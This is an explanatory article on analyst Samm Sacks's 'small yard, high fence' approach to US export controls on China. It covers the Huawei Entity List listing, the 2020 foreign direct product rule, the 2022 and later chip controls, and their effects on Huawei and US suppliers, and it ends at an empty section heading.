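# Samm Sacks on US export controls, entity listings and US-China technology decoupling

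## Who Samm Sacks is and how the US controls work

Samm Sacks is a US analyst of Chinese technology policy and a senior fellow at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center and the think tank New America. Since 2018 she has argued that the United States should restrict only a few technologies and Chinese companies, but do so strictly, an approach that US officials came to call "small yard, high fence". She opposes fully separating the two countries' technology sectors.

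In a June 2020 podcast interview, the Technology Policy Institute's *Samm Sacks on the US-China Technology Relationship, Huawei, TikTok, and More* (2020), Sacks said that the openness of US universities and companies had been a source of innovation, prosperity and security, and that Beijing had taken advantage of it. She said the United States therefore needed guardrails, but was probably putting them in the wrong places.

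At a conference in April 2026, Sacks said that she had spent the better part of 15 years on Chinese technology policy, in the national security community as a linguist and in the private sector, according to a transcript published by the podcast host Kaiser Kuo (Kuo (2026), in *The China Debate We're Not Having*). She also worked at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute, before New America and Yale. Her business background shows in the 2020 interview, where she relied repeatedly on what executives and multinational companies in China had told her, for instance that Chinese officials negotiate over data rules rather than enforce them to the letter.

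It also gives her an interest that readers should know about. *Testimony of Samm Sacks* (2023), her written statement to a House of Representatives subcommittee that February, discloses that she advises corporate clients on China's technology policies, but does not name them. Companies that sell to China generally do better under narrow controls than under broad ones, though her advisory work is not evidence against any particular argument she makes. She specialises in cross-border data, the subject of the 2023 testimony and much of her other work, including a book in progress on data and trust between the United States and China. Export controls on chips are a neighbouring subject that involves a good deal of law.

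### Licences and the Entity List

An export control is a rule that requires companies to get a government licence before sending certain goods, software or know-how abroad. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, handles licensing for most dual-use technology, which has both civilian and military uses. Its rules are called the Export Administration Regulations.

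A supplier must first establish whether the regulations cover the item. They cover US-origin goods, software and technology, as well as foreign-made products that contain more than a minimum share of US content, generally 25 per cent by value, according to the law firm Davis Polk (2019). If the regulations cover the item, the need for a licence depends on what it is, where it is going, who will receive it and what they will do with it. BIS then judges the application under a stated policy. Under case-by-case review, officials weigh each application on its facts. Under a presumption of denial, they start from a refusal and the applicant has to give them a reason to approve it.

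The Entity List restricts exports according to who receives them. It is the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with controlled US items without a licence. BIS added Huawei, the Chinese maker of telecoms equipment and phones, in May 2019, along with 68 affiliates in 26 countries. To do so, BIS needed a reasonable basis to conclude that the company was acting against US national security or foreign policy interests, and it cited, among other things, a US indictment of Huawei for alleged sanctions violations.

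Suppliers immediately needed a licence for any item subject to the regulations, however ordinary, if it was going to Huawei. The usual licence exceptions no longer applied, and BIS reviewed applications under a presumption of denial. Whoever supplies the item must obtain the licence, even if the supplier is a company outside the United States.

An Entity List entry is narrower than US Treasury sanctions. Davis Polk stressed that Huawei kept its access to the US financial system and that the listing did not stop US companies from buying from it. A separate executive order of the same month dealt with purchases of foreign telecoms equipment. BIS also softened the listing's initial effect with a 90-day temporary general licence, which let suppliers maintain existing Huawei networks and handsets, tell the company about security flaws and work with it on 5G standards. BIS extended the licence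 several times, finally to 13 August 2020.

### One chip under three sets of rules

A single sale can illustrate the rules. HiSilicon, Huawei's in-house chip division, designs a phone processor that Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes in Taiwan, using some US machines and software. Suppose the finished chip is worth $100, including $10 of US content.

In 2018 TSMC could ship that chip to Huawei without a US licence. Huawei was not on the Entity List, and the chip's 10 per cent US content was well below the 25 per cent threshold. The machines in the factory do not count towards the threshold because they are not part of the chip. A foreign direct product rule already extended US licensing to some goods made abroad with US technology, software or equipment, but its scope was narrow. Morrison Foerster's *The Commerce Department Modifies "Direct Product Rule"* says the rule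 was intended for items that foreign factories produced with certain US technology that itself needed an export licence. *BIS Introduces Significant Restrictions on Huawei* (2020), a note from another law firm, Hughes Hubbard, says foreign manufacturers could use controlled US equipment and technology to make and sell most products without coming under US export controls.

After Huawei was listed in May 2019, a California company needed a licence to sell it a US-made component and could expect a refusal. TSMC still did not need a licence for this sale, because an Entity List entry adds a licence requirement only for items that the regulations already cover, and they did not cover a chip with $10 of US content. If the US content had been $30, TSMC would have needed a licence too.

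In May 2020 BIS brought the chip itself under the regulations by rewriting the foreign direct product rule for Huawei alone, in an amendment to its *Export Administration Regulations* (2020). The new rule applied if the chip met two conditions. It had to be the product of certain US technology or software, or be made on equipment that was itself such a product. It also had to derive from software or technology that Huawei or a listed affiliate had developed, according to Akin Gump's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls over Foreign-Made Items* (2020). A chip designed by HiSilicon and made on US machines met both conditions. The share of US content in the chip no longer mattered, and TSMC needed a US licence to deliver such a chip from Taiwan to a Chinese customer.

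A month later, Sacks gave much the same account to the Technology Policy Institute, saying that the amendment closed a loophole for third-party suppliers, that TSMC was its main target, and that everyone assumed BIS would refuse the licences. Suppliers could keep shipping certain items already in production until 14 September 2020, according to Thompson Hine's *Commerce Issues Interim Final Rule Addressing Foreign-Produced Direct Products* (2020). In August 2020 BIS revised the rule again, listed more Huawei affiliates and replaced the temporary general licence with a more limited authorisation, according to Visual Compliance's *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

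### The October 2022 controls

The controls that BIS announced on 7 October 2022 apply to all of China, whereas the Huawei rules apply to one company and its affiliates. A Chinese buyer's suppliers may therefore need a licence even if the buyer is not on any list. CSIS's *Assessing the New Semiconductor Export Controls*, written that month, described the controls as having two parts, one that keeps the most advanced chips out of China and one that keeps China from learning to make them.

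The first part covers the chips that power supercomputers and artificial intelligence (AI), along with supplies for supercomputing in China. The second covers chipmaking equipment, the parts needed to build or maintain it, and software for designing chips. The cutoff is at about the 14 to 18 nanometre process, where smaller numbers mean more advanced chips. Older kinds of chips, at 28 nanometres and above, go into many consumer products and are not the target. Certain "US persons", a legal term that includes citizens, permanent residents and US companies, also need a licence to support the development or production of chips in China, which can apply to an engineer even if she ships nothing.

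The stated purpose had also changed. In September 2022, Jake Sullivan, then national security adviser, said that staying a couple of generations ahead of competitors was no longer enough and that the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies. CSIS also pointed to military-civil fusion, the Chinese government's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes, which makes it harder to tell civilian customers from military ones. If the two can't be told apart, a control on named military buyers will miss some of them, which is the main reason to apply a rule to the whole country instead.

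### The rules up to December 2026

The controls have grown since 2022, but the government has also eased or suspended some of them. The Trump administration restricted sales of Nvidia's H20, a lower-end AI chip, to China in April 2025 and allowed them again in July, according to Semafor's *Debatable* (2025). On 30 September 2025 BIS extended Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed organisations. It suspended that rule in November 2025, and BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls* (2026) extends the suspension until 10 January 2027. On 8 December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the much more powerful H200 to China if the US government received 25 per cent. BIS changed its licensing policy to match on 15 January 2026. A new rule on chips in third countries took effect on 19 November 2026. Within days, Treasury Secretary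 Scott Bessent said that Nvidia's exports to China needed no further restrictions, according to PBS News' *Bessent says no further restrictions are needed for Nvidia chip exports* (2026).

The suspended rule, which DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) calls the "50% Affiliates Rule", would mostly affect subsidiaries that BIS has not listed. In 2019 BIS had to name Huawei's 68 affiliates one by one. With the rule in force, ownership alone would be enough to bring such affiliates under the controls.

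The January 2026 change loosened the controls less than the announcement suggested. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moves the H200 and comparable or weaker chips from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, but only if the exporter meets a list of conditions. The exporter must show that US customers will not wait longer for their orders, and its shipments to China and Macau may not exceed half of its US shipments of the same product. A US laboratory must test samples before export, and the Chinese recipient must screen its customers to keep out unauthorised remote users.

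The government collects its 25 per cent through an import tariff. The new policy applies only to exports from the United States, but nearly all such chips are made abroad, so they have to enter the country before they can go on to China. On 14 January 2026 Trump put a 25 per cent tariff on imports of certain advanced chips, including the H200. Chips that support the US technology supply chain are exempt, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action on Certain Advanced Computing Chips* (2026). Pillsbury's *Trump Administration Takes Several Trade Actions Targeting Advanced AI Semiconductors* (2026) interprets this as leaving, in practice, the chips bound for China. Bloomberg likewise called the tariff part of the Nvidia deal, in a headline quoted by Clifford (2026) in *White House Details Chip Import Tariff Order Under Section 232*.

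The November 2026 rule addresses a different gap, which is that Chinese companies that could not import advanced chips could still rent the use of them in data centres abroad. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that Chinese companies were training AI models this way in countries such as Malaysia and Thailand. Under BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), a supplier needs a licence if it knows that the chips will go to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that provides significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops and social media.

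Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) puts the threshold for "significant" at 12 million units of total processing performance, the regulations' measure of a chip's computing capacity. The January policy's ceiling is just under 21,000 units per chip, so around 570 chips at that ceiling would reach the threshold. Data centres that already serve such customers above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence.

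The same rule requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that buyers will divert them. Companies with a US parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. At the same time, BIS repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, a worldwide licensing scheme that it had never enforced. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the new rule, according to the press release from BIS (2026). The public can comment on it until 19 January 2027, nine days after the suspension of the affiliates rule ends.

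## Which technologies and companies Sacks would restrict

In "small yard, high fence", the yard is the set of technologies the government decides to protect, and the fence is the restrictions around them. Sacks and Lorand Laskai, then a researcher at the Council on Foreign Relations, set out the idea in *Foreign Affairs* in October 2018. They wanted policymakers to choose only a few technologies and protect those aggressively. Majalla also carried the article, under the title *The Right Way to Protect America's Innovation Advantage*.

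The article was more about investment than exports. President Trump had just signed a law widening the powers of the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of US companies. Laskai and Sacks welcomed closer scrutiny of Chinese state-backed funds that invest in young US technology firms, but they thought the law's definitions were too loose. They cited the researcher Martin Chorzempa, who had written that the law's criteria for advanced technology might even cover Netflix because it uses algorithms to recommend films. They proposed narrowing the criteria by asking which technologies matter most to national security and where China is furthest behind, since that is where it has the most reason to steal.

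### Where the phrase came from and who took it up

Laskai and Sacks credited the phrase to Robert Gates, a former US defence secretary, though his wording was a little different. In an April 2010 speech, *Remarks by Secretary Gates to the Business Executives for National Security*, Gates (2010) called for "higher walls" around "fewer, more critical items". In a fact sheet released the same day, the White House promised "high walls around a smaller yard", as quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *Export Control Policy as a Guide to Secrecy Reform*. The Arms Control Association's *Gates Outlines Export Control Overhaul* has a third version, "higher fences around fewer items".

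Gates mainly wanted to fix a licensing system that wasted effort on allies. Officials reviewed tens of thousands of applications for exports to European Union and NATO countries and approved well over 95 per cent of them. As a CIA official in 1982, he had found that the list of controlled technologies was too long for the intelligence agencies to monitor, and that it included things anyone could buy at Radio Shack. A shorter list would let the government enforce the controls that mattered. Sacks kept this reasoning but applied it to trade with China, which was not the focus of Gates's speech.

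The Biden administration adopted the phrase in October 2022, five days after it announced the chip controls. In *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*, Sullivan (2022) noted that think tanks and universities had cited the concept for years and said, "We are now implementing it." In remarks with the same title on 16 September 2022, he had called leadership in computing, biotechnology and clean energy technology a national security imperative.

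Critics say the yard did not stay small. The technology analyst Paul Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, argues that Sullivan's definition of national security took in whole supply chains, from chips to wind turbines. Triolo is a partner at an advisory firm and has co-written several pieces with Sacks, so he is not an entirely independent source. He also reads a lot into the September speech, in which Sullivan next discussed strengthening innovation at home, not banning exports of wind turbines. BIS's later actions support Triolo's argument better. The bureau issued further rules in October 2023 and December 2024 and has added more than a thousand Chinese firms to the Entity List since 2022.

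Geoffrey Gertz of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, also saw a significant expansion. In The New York Times' *Goodbye to Small Yard, High Fence* (2024), he argued that the administration wanted to change technology competition fundamentally without disturbing the world economy, and that these goals conflicted. His colleague Emily Kilcrease said in *Emily Kilcrease, Senior Fellow at CNAS, speaks to USSC's Economic Security* that the original idea was to stay one or two generations ahead of China while allowing most commercial trade in dual-use goods. If that is right, Sullivan had already abandoned the idea when he used its name, because he wanted as large a lead as possible.

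Sullivan (2026) disagrees. *The Tech High Ground* still recommends a small yard and a high fence, and gives the Biden chip controls as an example. The phrase can't settle the dispute because it sets no limit on the size of the yard, which depends on the test for what goes inside.

### Three conditions for a technology

On 8 May 2019, Sacks offered the House Foreign Affairs Committee a test for which technologies to control more strictly. A technology would have to meet all three of the test's conditions.

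Sacks would restrict a technology only if it is essential to military technology. She excluded technology that the military merely uses or could use, since the defence industry relies more and more on ordinary commercial products. Without that limit, office computers would qualify. Sacks acknowledged that separating essential military technology from dual-use technology was still a challenge. Gates had mentioned electronic components that were in many third-generation mobile phones and were also important parts of radars that can defeat stealth aircraft. Such a component is an ordinary commercial product, but the radar may not work without it.

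Knowledge of the technology must also be scarce outside a small group of experts in the United States or like-minded countries. This rules out restrictions on anything that engineers elsewhere already know how to make or can learn to make from published work. Refusing a licence for a machine or a blueprint achieves little if the buyer's own engineers can produce the same thing.

Finally, the United States must be ahead, and the technology must be developed only there or in other countries that enforce similar export controls. This rules out controls on products that Chinese customers could get from a supplier whose government does not restrict them. Sacks wanted officials to consult technical experts regularly about small differences between US and foreign products. She warned that if officials overestimate the US lead, manufacturers will start replacing US parts so that US export rules no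 longer apply to their products, and foreign companies with similar parts will win the business.

The Biden administration later described a test of its own. Sullivan (2024), in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan at the Brookings Institution*, listed four questions that officials asked before imposing a control:

- Is the technology, or will it probably become, foundational to national security?
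- Does the United States have a distinct advantage that competitors are trying hard to close?
- Can competitors get substitutes, either by developing them or from third countries?
- How broad a coalition could Washington plausibly build around the control?

The questions about advantage and substitutes are close to Sacks's requirement that the United States be truly ahead. The other two are looser than her conditions. A technology can be "foundational" to national security without being essential to any weapon, and Sacks asked whether other supplier countries already enforced similar controls, not whether they might be persuaded to. So two officials could agree that the yard should be small and still disagree about many products.

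### Why she gave no fixed list

Sacks told the House committee that she could not draw up a list of emerging technologies to prioritise, and that nobody could know in advance which ones would prove crucial to national security. She considered the Commerce Department's published list of candidates for new controls open-ended and vague. She preferred to give officials principles for drawing up a specific list. Military and non-military experts, including people from companies that seldom deal with export controls, would then keep reviewing it. Gates had wanted a similar list in 2010, with tiers that items would move down as they became less sensitive.

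After a Senate hearing in March 2019, Senator Todd Young asked Sacks in writing for the top three technologies that belonged in the yard. Her reply, published in the Senate Commerce Committee's hearing record, *China* (2023), named two. She said that some kinds of chipmaking equipment, such as photolithography machines, which print circuit patterns onto silicon, should "perhaps" face stronger restriction. She also thought stronger export restrictions on quantum computing were worth considering, partly because a powerful quantum computer could probably break the encryption that protects information on the internet.

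Neither photolithography machines nor quantum computing fits her three conditions neatly. She argued that photolithography machines could eventually let China replace foreign chip suppliers, and she called this critical to US technological competitiveness, but she did not argue that the machines were essential to military technology. She described the development of quantum computing as competitive across governments, firms and research institutions, which makes it doubtful that knowledge was scarce or that the United States was clearly ahead. Her answers were tentative, and the conditions may be stricter than her judgement about particular cases.

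### Facial recognition and the limits of export controls

Sacks cited facial recognition software as an example of where export controls stop working. The same software can help a shop identify its customers or a military choose targets for drone strikes. Companies produce much of the best work and publish some or all of it online, where a foreign military can obtain it fairly easily.

Facial recognition software meets none of her three conditions. The military can use it, but it is not essential to military technology in her strict sense. Knowledge of it is not scarce, because the code is public. Nor is the United States its only source, since Laskai and Sacks wrote in 2018 that Chinese start-ups excelled at computer vision, which includes facial recognition. A licence requirement would apply to a US company that sold the finished product, but a Chinese laboratory could still download published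 code or write its own.

A technology that does not meet Sacks's conditions for restriction can still do a great deal of harm. She told the committee that Chinese authorities were using facial recognition and other technologies in the mass surveillance and detention of Uighurs and others in Xinjiang, and that estimates of the number of people affected ranged from hundreds of thousands to more than a million. Her conditions are based on military importance and the US lead, so a technology does not meet them just because a government uses it to abuse its own citizens.

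For such research, she proposed international standards instead. The United States would work through bodies such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to agree on how researchers should assess a joint AI project with a Chinese partner. Researchers would consider whether the Chinese government might co-opt the work, how far the technology had already spread, how close it was to practical use and what form the collaboration took. Outside auditors might check the results. She said that many US companies were already discussing these questions internally and that a standard would give them a fuller framework.

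Sacks conceded that standards were not a complete answer. Her proposal does not say who would stop a project that failed the assessment, and it would do nothing about code already public. She defended it as better than ignoring the problem or cutting all AI research ties with China. She also thought a ban on joint research would sacrifice benefits, including access to Chinese talent and some knowledge of what Chinese researchers were doing.

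### How she would judge a company

A government can still restrict particular users of a technology that is hard to control. Laskai and Sacks proposed a test for Chinese companies in 2018, though they designed it for vetting investors and research partners, not buyers of US exports. They would check who owns the company's stock, how the company is governed and whether it has sizeable contracts with the Chinese military or defence industry. They would treat it as a warning sign if the main investors included state-owned enterprises or state-backed venture funds, or if executives had close ties to the state through earlier jobs or personal connections.

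They gave much less weight to routine ties with the Communist Party. A Chinese company may have to set up a Party office, attend Party meetings and join government associations to survive. Honorific titles from government bodies are common too. None of this shows that the company does military research or takes orders from the leadership.

Suppose one software company has a Party office and an award from its provincial government, but its founders own it and it sells only to retailers. Another has no awards, but a state-backed fund owns a large stake in it and its main customer is a defence contractor. The test would flag the second company and probably clear the first. A national-origin restriction would treat the two alike, because it applies to a company or person for being Chinese, whatever their conduct.

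Sacks has consistently opposed restrictions based on national origin. In *China Challenges to U.S. Commerce*, her March 2019 Senate testimony, Sacks (2019) called export controls and investment reviews scalpels, "not blunt instruments", and described blanket bans and discrimination by national origin as overreach. Two months later she told the House committee that not all Chinese students, researchers and scientists were spies, and that treating them as spies was dangerous to US interests. In June 2020 she told the Technology Policy Institute that she thought most of the new US measures were about national origin. She said people in Washington saw both China and Chinese companies as monolithic.

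Sacks objects to treating Chinese origin as sufficient grounds for a restriction, but she does not ask officials to ignore nationality. Her test for companies is meant for Chinese firms. She told the Technology Policy Institute that some of these firms work for the security services and that blocking investment and trade with certain firms makes sense. In 2023 she told Congress that some risks from China require tools specific to China.

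### Security risks and economic competition

In her February 2023 testimony on data, Sacks asked Congress to distinguish risks to national security from risks to economic competitiveness. She argued that if the Chinese government combined large datasets about Americans, the security danger would fall mainly on people with security clearances or access to critical infrastructure, whom Chinese agents could blackmail or manipulate. Beijing is already presumed to hold the stolen personnel records of about 21 million people from the US Office of Personnel Management. She thought the economic effect might be larger, because Chinese companies could use data from abroad to build AI products that suit customers in many countries and take market share from US firms.

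The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A government can protect a limited group of officials without banning every Chinese app, and it can respond to a commercial rival by helping its own companies compete. If officials call both problems "security", they may choose a ban in either case. By this distinction, Sacks's 2019 argument for restricting photolithography machines was largely economic.

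Her preferred remedy was a federal privacy law that would limit what any company, Chinese or American, may collect and keep. She argued that even if the Chinese-owned video app TikTok came under American ownership, it and its competitors could legally sell data to brokers, who could pass it on to China's security services. Banning one app would leave that route open. She had similarly told the Technology Policy Institute in 2020 that if companies keep less data, a Chinese owner has less to hand over and a state-sponsored hacker has less to steal from an American firm. But companies would still keep some data, and a privacy law alone would not prevent a Chinese owner from giving it to Beijing.

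Sacks also thought that talk of security discouraged debate. In the 2020 interview she discussed a Senate bill to stop Americans' data from going to China and other named adversaries. Asked whether any policymakers were pushing back, she said she had heard none, because people saw it as a national security issue and protest as "unpatriotic". She later said that some members of Congress had been receptive to her alternative.

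Sacks was still questioning the framing in April 2026, at the Washington conference whose transcript Kuo published. When the moderator asked the panel whether "rivalry" was the right word for US-China technology relations, Sacks answered that "rivalry serves specific actors and specific interests". Kuo quotes this in a summary without saying whom she meant. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon cyber policy official, thought the word was right. Sacks's remark is a reason to check who gains from a proposed restriction, but companies that sell to China have interests too, and knowing who gains does not show whether the restriction would work.

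### Military-civil fusion and shell companies

Sacks's approach depends on telling dangerous buyers from harmless ones. Matthew Pottinger (2024), a deputy national security adviser in the first Trump administration, told the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2024 that this distinction was becoming an illusion. He was arguing for limits on US investment in China, but much of his reasoning also applies to exports.

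Pottinger's case rests partly on Chinese law and policy. Besides military-civil fusion, he cited a 2017 intelligence law that obliges all organisations and citizens to assist the intelligence services. Party cells influence decisions inside nominally private companies. He gave the example of 4Paradigm, an AI company with US investors that reportedly sold software for battalion command decisions to the Chinese military. Sullivan accepts much of the premise, writing in his 2026 article that China has "no meaningful separation" between the military and civilian realms.

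Triolo replies that military-civil fusion is a vague policy and that every country's military draws on civilian technology. Those points are fair, but they don't help an exporter who wants to know where a product will end up. Sacks takes the problem seriously. Her 2018 article gave military-civil fusion as a reason to screen Chinese investment, and in 2020 she described how Chinese buyers had obtained dual-use technology for supposedly civilian customers when it could end up with the military. The Institute for Security and Technology's *How China Builds AI Power* (2026) says she was on a May 2026 panel that discussed the continued relevance of military-civil fusion, but it does not attribute views to individual speakers.

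Her three conditions suggest a partial answer, though she did not present them as one. If a technology meets all three, the government can refuse it to every Chinese buyer without working out which ones are civilian. If knowledge of it is widespread or other countries sell it freely, a refusal would not keep it from the Chinese military for long. The difficult case is a technology that only the United States and its allies can supply and that civilians mostly buy, but that armed forces also find very useful. On a strict reading it is not essential to military technology, so Sacks's test would leave it unrestricted. Pottinger's objection is strong in this case, because a control could deny the Chinese military something it can't get elsewhere.

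Pottinger also argued that checking companies one at a time is hopeless. Chinese firms commonly use shell companies and subsidiaries to evade US controls, and Beijing has cracked down on the research and due-diligence firms that might expose them. The US Treasury's list of Chinese military-industrial companies, which bars Americans from investing in them, had only 68 names, and the Treasury had added none since December 2021. Pottinger wanted rules for entire sectors instead, which he said would be simpler and take fewer resources, as Magnier reported in *US should tighten restrictions on China's access to key technologies*. He included biotechnology, robotics and green energy as well as chips, AI and quantum computing.

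Laskai and Sacks had conceded part of this in 2018, when they called vetting every Chinese firm that invests in US technology "virtually impossible". They expected any attempt to produce rules that either stifled investment or let bad actors through. They proposed choosing the technologies first, so that officials would have far fewer companies to examine. Pottinger would also start with technologies, but he and they disagree about how many to cover and whether to examine companies within a chosen sector or exclude them all.

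Sacks's answer on shell companies is weaker. Neither the 2018 article nor her written testimony from 2019 and 2023 mentions them. The article said that telling good actors from bad was "not as difficult as it seems", given the right questions, corporate due diligence and intelligence. If Pottinger is right about the crackdown, telling them apart has become harder since. His own examples suggest that it is still possible, because he drew them from press reports and public Chinese documents. But those examples concern prominent companies, and shell companies are designed to avoid that kind of attention.

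BIS's suspended affiliates rule, which, like Sacks's company test, is based on ownership, could close some of the gap without covering a whole sector. But it would miss a shell company whose real owner is hidden. A sector-wide ban on sales to China would catch that company if it were in China, but not if it bought the goods through a front in a third country.

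## What the Huawei listing and the October 2022 chip controls could achieve

In June 2020, Sacks told the Technology Policy Institute that Huawei's equipment should stay out of US networks, especially the critical ones. She thought the foreign direct product rule, which BIS had rewritten a month earlier, could do the company serious damage. She also warned that it would hurt US suppliers, because buyers around the world were beginning to avoid them.

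These views are compatible because keeping Huawei equipment out of US networks is a separate measure from the Entity List and the 2020 rule, which limit what Huawei can buy. A government could ban the equipment at home and still let US companies sell Huawei the parts for its phones.

When the host asked whether the 2020 rule did more good than harm, Sacks said it depended on the aim. If the aim was to damage Huawei and its global ambitions, "this is the way to do that". HiSilicon might have managed without buying US parts directly, but it relied on outside suppliers such as TSMC.

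US officials had several aims in listing Huawei. BIS cited alleged sanctions violations. Other policymakers feared that China would spy through Huawei's 5G equipment, and some wanted to "kill" or "cripple" the company, according to *Backfire*, an October 2025 report by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank. Whether the listing worked depends on the aim. If Huawei lost its phone business but kept selling network equipment abroad, officials who wanted a weaker Huawei would have partly succeeded, and those who feared spying would have gained very little.

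### Security measures as trade leverage

Sacks had already questioned the government's motives in a late 2019 interview with the political scientist Ian Bremmer, GZERO Media's *The US and China's Great Decoupling*. Meng Wanzhou, Huawei's chief financial officer, was under house arrest in Canada while the United States sought her extradition on charges related to sanctions on Iran. Sacks said that such charges had precedents and that she was in no position to evaluate them. But she did not think they were reasonable grounds for bringing Meng to the United States, and she said Meng was arrested "specifically to get leverage" over Beijing in the trade talks. She offered no evidence of that motive in the interview.

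She was more favourable about the Entity List additions of October 2019, which covered Chinese facial recognition and AI companies that had supplied tools for mass detention in Xinjiang. She applauded the government for acting but called the timing "weird". The detentions had been public knowledge for months, and Vice President Mike Pence had repeatedly cancelled a speech criticising them because it might derail the trade talks, yet the listings came at a key moment in those talks. Sacks thought the administration might have wanted a bargaining chip, or the officials most hostile to China might have wanted the talks to fail. If that second explanation was right, the attempt failed, because President Trump still wanted a deal.

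Sacks approved of these listings even though facial recognition software does not meet the three conditions from her 2019 testimony, so those conditions are not her only grounds for supporting an export control. The listings singled out companies for what they had done, an approach she prefers to restrictions based on national origin.

Her complaint about timing has a practical implication she did not spell out. If Beijing thinks the US would trade away a security measure, it has a reason to bargain, and the affected companies have a reason to wait for the measure to be lifted. BIS's affiliates rule, suspended during the trade truce of November 2025, raises the same problem.

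### How Huawei fared

When BIS listed Huawei, US companies were selling it more than $11 billion worth of goods and made up 33 of its 92 top suppliers.

| Measure | Before the 2020 rule took effect | Low point | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei's share of world smartphone shipments | 20% (2019) | Almost zero | 4% (December 2024) |
| Huawei's share of smartphone sales in China | 38% (2020) | About 5% (2021) | About 18% (April 2025) |
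| HiSilicon's share of world smartphone chips | 16% (second quarter of 2020) | Zero (second quarter of 2022) | 4% (first quarter of 2025) |
| Huawei's share of world telecoms equipment | 29% (early 2018) | Not given | 31% (2024) |

Sacks was right that the rule would hurt Huawei. Its phone business collapsed within about two years and has only partly recovered, mostly in China. The fall looks slightly worse than it was because Huawei sold its cheaper phone brand, Honor, in 2020 to a group that included state-backed investors. Huawei and Honor together averaged 29 per cent of Chinese smartphone sales from 2022 to 2024. Huawei's network equipment business, which worried security officials most, did not shrink.

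Huawei's total revenue peaked in 2020 and was still below that peak in 2024, at $124 billion by ITIF's count. China's share of revenue rose from 59 per cent in 2019 to 71 per cent in 2024. ITIF reports that revenue grew by 4 per cent in China and fell by 7 per cent elsewhere over that period, which matches those shares only if both figures are yearly averages. In that case, revenue outside China fell by about 30 per cent in five years, but growth in China offset the loss, and total revenue was roughly unchanged after inflation.

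In 2023 Huawei released a phone whose 7 nanometre main chip had a built-in 5G modem, although the controls had effectively cut the company off from 5G technology. HiSilicon designed the chip and the Chinese manufacturer SMIC made it, according to CSIS. HiSilicon had already designed a 7 nanometre phone chip in 2018, when it could still use TSMC's factories, so five years later Huawei was back at the same level. Sacks had not predicted how long the damage would last.

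ITIF's figures support the claim that Huawei survived and now depends much less on US suppliers, which is weaker than ITIF's conclusion that the controls backfired and that Huawei is now more innovative. It is also unclear from the figures how much of the drop in dependence was due to the controls. According to ITIF, Huawei began preparing in 2012, after a critical report from a congressional committee, and its stocks of raw materials grew by more than 86 per cent from 2017 to 2018. After the listing, the central and Shenzhen governments gave it about $30 billion for chip factories.

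### The price for US suppliers

Huawei has gone a long way towards replacing US parts to escape US export rules. It says it had replaced more than 13,000 components and redesigned over 4,000 circuit boards by 2023. It also released its own operating system, HarmonyOS, in August 2019, a year before the controls effectively cut off its access to Google's version of Android. ITIF found evidence that Huawei had been preparing such a system as early as 2013 or 2014.

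Designing out US parts works best against the older rule, which sets a threshold for US content, and does much less against the 2020 rule. Even if HiSilicon removed every US part from a chip, TSMC would still need a licence to make it on US equipment. Getting around the 2020 rule requires a factory that has no US machines or is willing to ignore the rule, and either is much harder to find than a different component.

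Sacks's warning was broader. She said she was hearing that countries outside the dispute had begun to see US parts as politically risky, and that US chip companies had complained to the Pentagon about losing sales worldwide. There is less evidence for this. In its 2020 annual report, quoted by ITIF, the US chipmaker Analog Devices said the restrictions were leading customers to stockpile its products or switch to suppliers that the rules did not cover. That supports Sacks, but one company's statement does not show how common these responses were.

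Chip-testing equipment is a clearer example of Huawei itself switching to an allied supplier. Teradyne, a US company, and Advantest, a Japanese one, make most of the world's supply. The controls stopped Teradyne from supplying Huawei but did not stop Advantest, which took over the business. Advantest's share of the world market rose from 43 per cent in 2020 to 58 per cent in 2024, while Teradyne's fell by a similar amount. Huawei's switch may not explain the whole change, since Teradyne's revenue fell only after 2021. But Sacks's third condition is meant to prevent controls like this, on products that a customer can buy from a country without the same control.

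ITIF estimates that US companies lost at least $33 billion in sales to Huawei from 2021 to 2024, or about $8 billion a year. It assumed that US suppliers would have kept receiving about a third of Huawei's operating costs without controls, and that they actually received 15 per cent. The 15 per cent figure is a guess, because BIS does not publish the licences it grants. ITIF considered it cautious because anecdotal evidence suggested 5 to 10 per cent.

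ITIF then ran the calculation four ways, with different assumptions about how fast Huawei would have grown and whether it would have dropped US suppliers anyway. The estimate covers only sales to Huawei. When Huawei's customers bought phones from Honor or other brands instead, some of those phones contained US chips, so the net loss to US companies was probably smaller.

### What Sacks said about the October 2022 controls

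Sacks seems to have said little in public about the October 2022 controls. Her testimony four months later was about data and did not assess them. She commented on them most directly in January 2023, in *China’s Data Policy and Digital Governance Future*, an interview with Jordan Schneider, host of the ChinaTalk podcast. She called the controls "potentially a game changer" with far-reaching consequences, but said many questions remained about how far they would go. She did not say whether she supported them.

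Sacks was cautious because, she said, talk of decoupling had been "more bark than bite" and the government had granted many licences after earlier controls and entity listings. ITIF's account of Huawei supports her point about licences. Qualcomm and Intel announced in November 2020 that they had licences to sell Huawei some products, and the government did not revoke them until May 2024.

She also noted that Beijing had not used its formal tools for retaliation, even over Huawei, and attributed this partly to economic pressure and a wish to keep attracting foreign investment and talent. But it had taken informal steps. Within months of the Huawei listing, Cisco executives said that Chinese state-owned companies had stopped inviting the company to bid for contracts. Beijing's restraint has since ended. Triolo describes Chinese countermeasures in critical minerals and rare earths, which Western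 manufacturers need.

### Her three conditions applied to chips and machines

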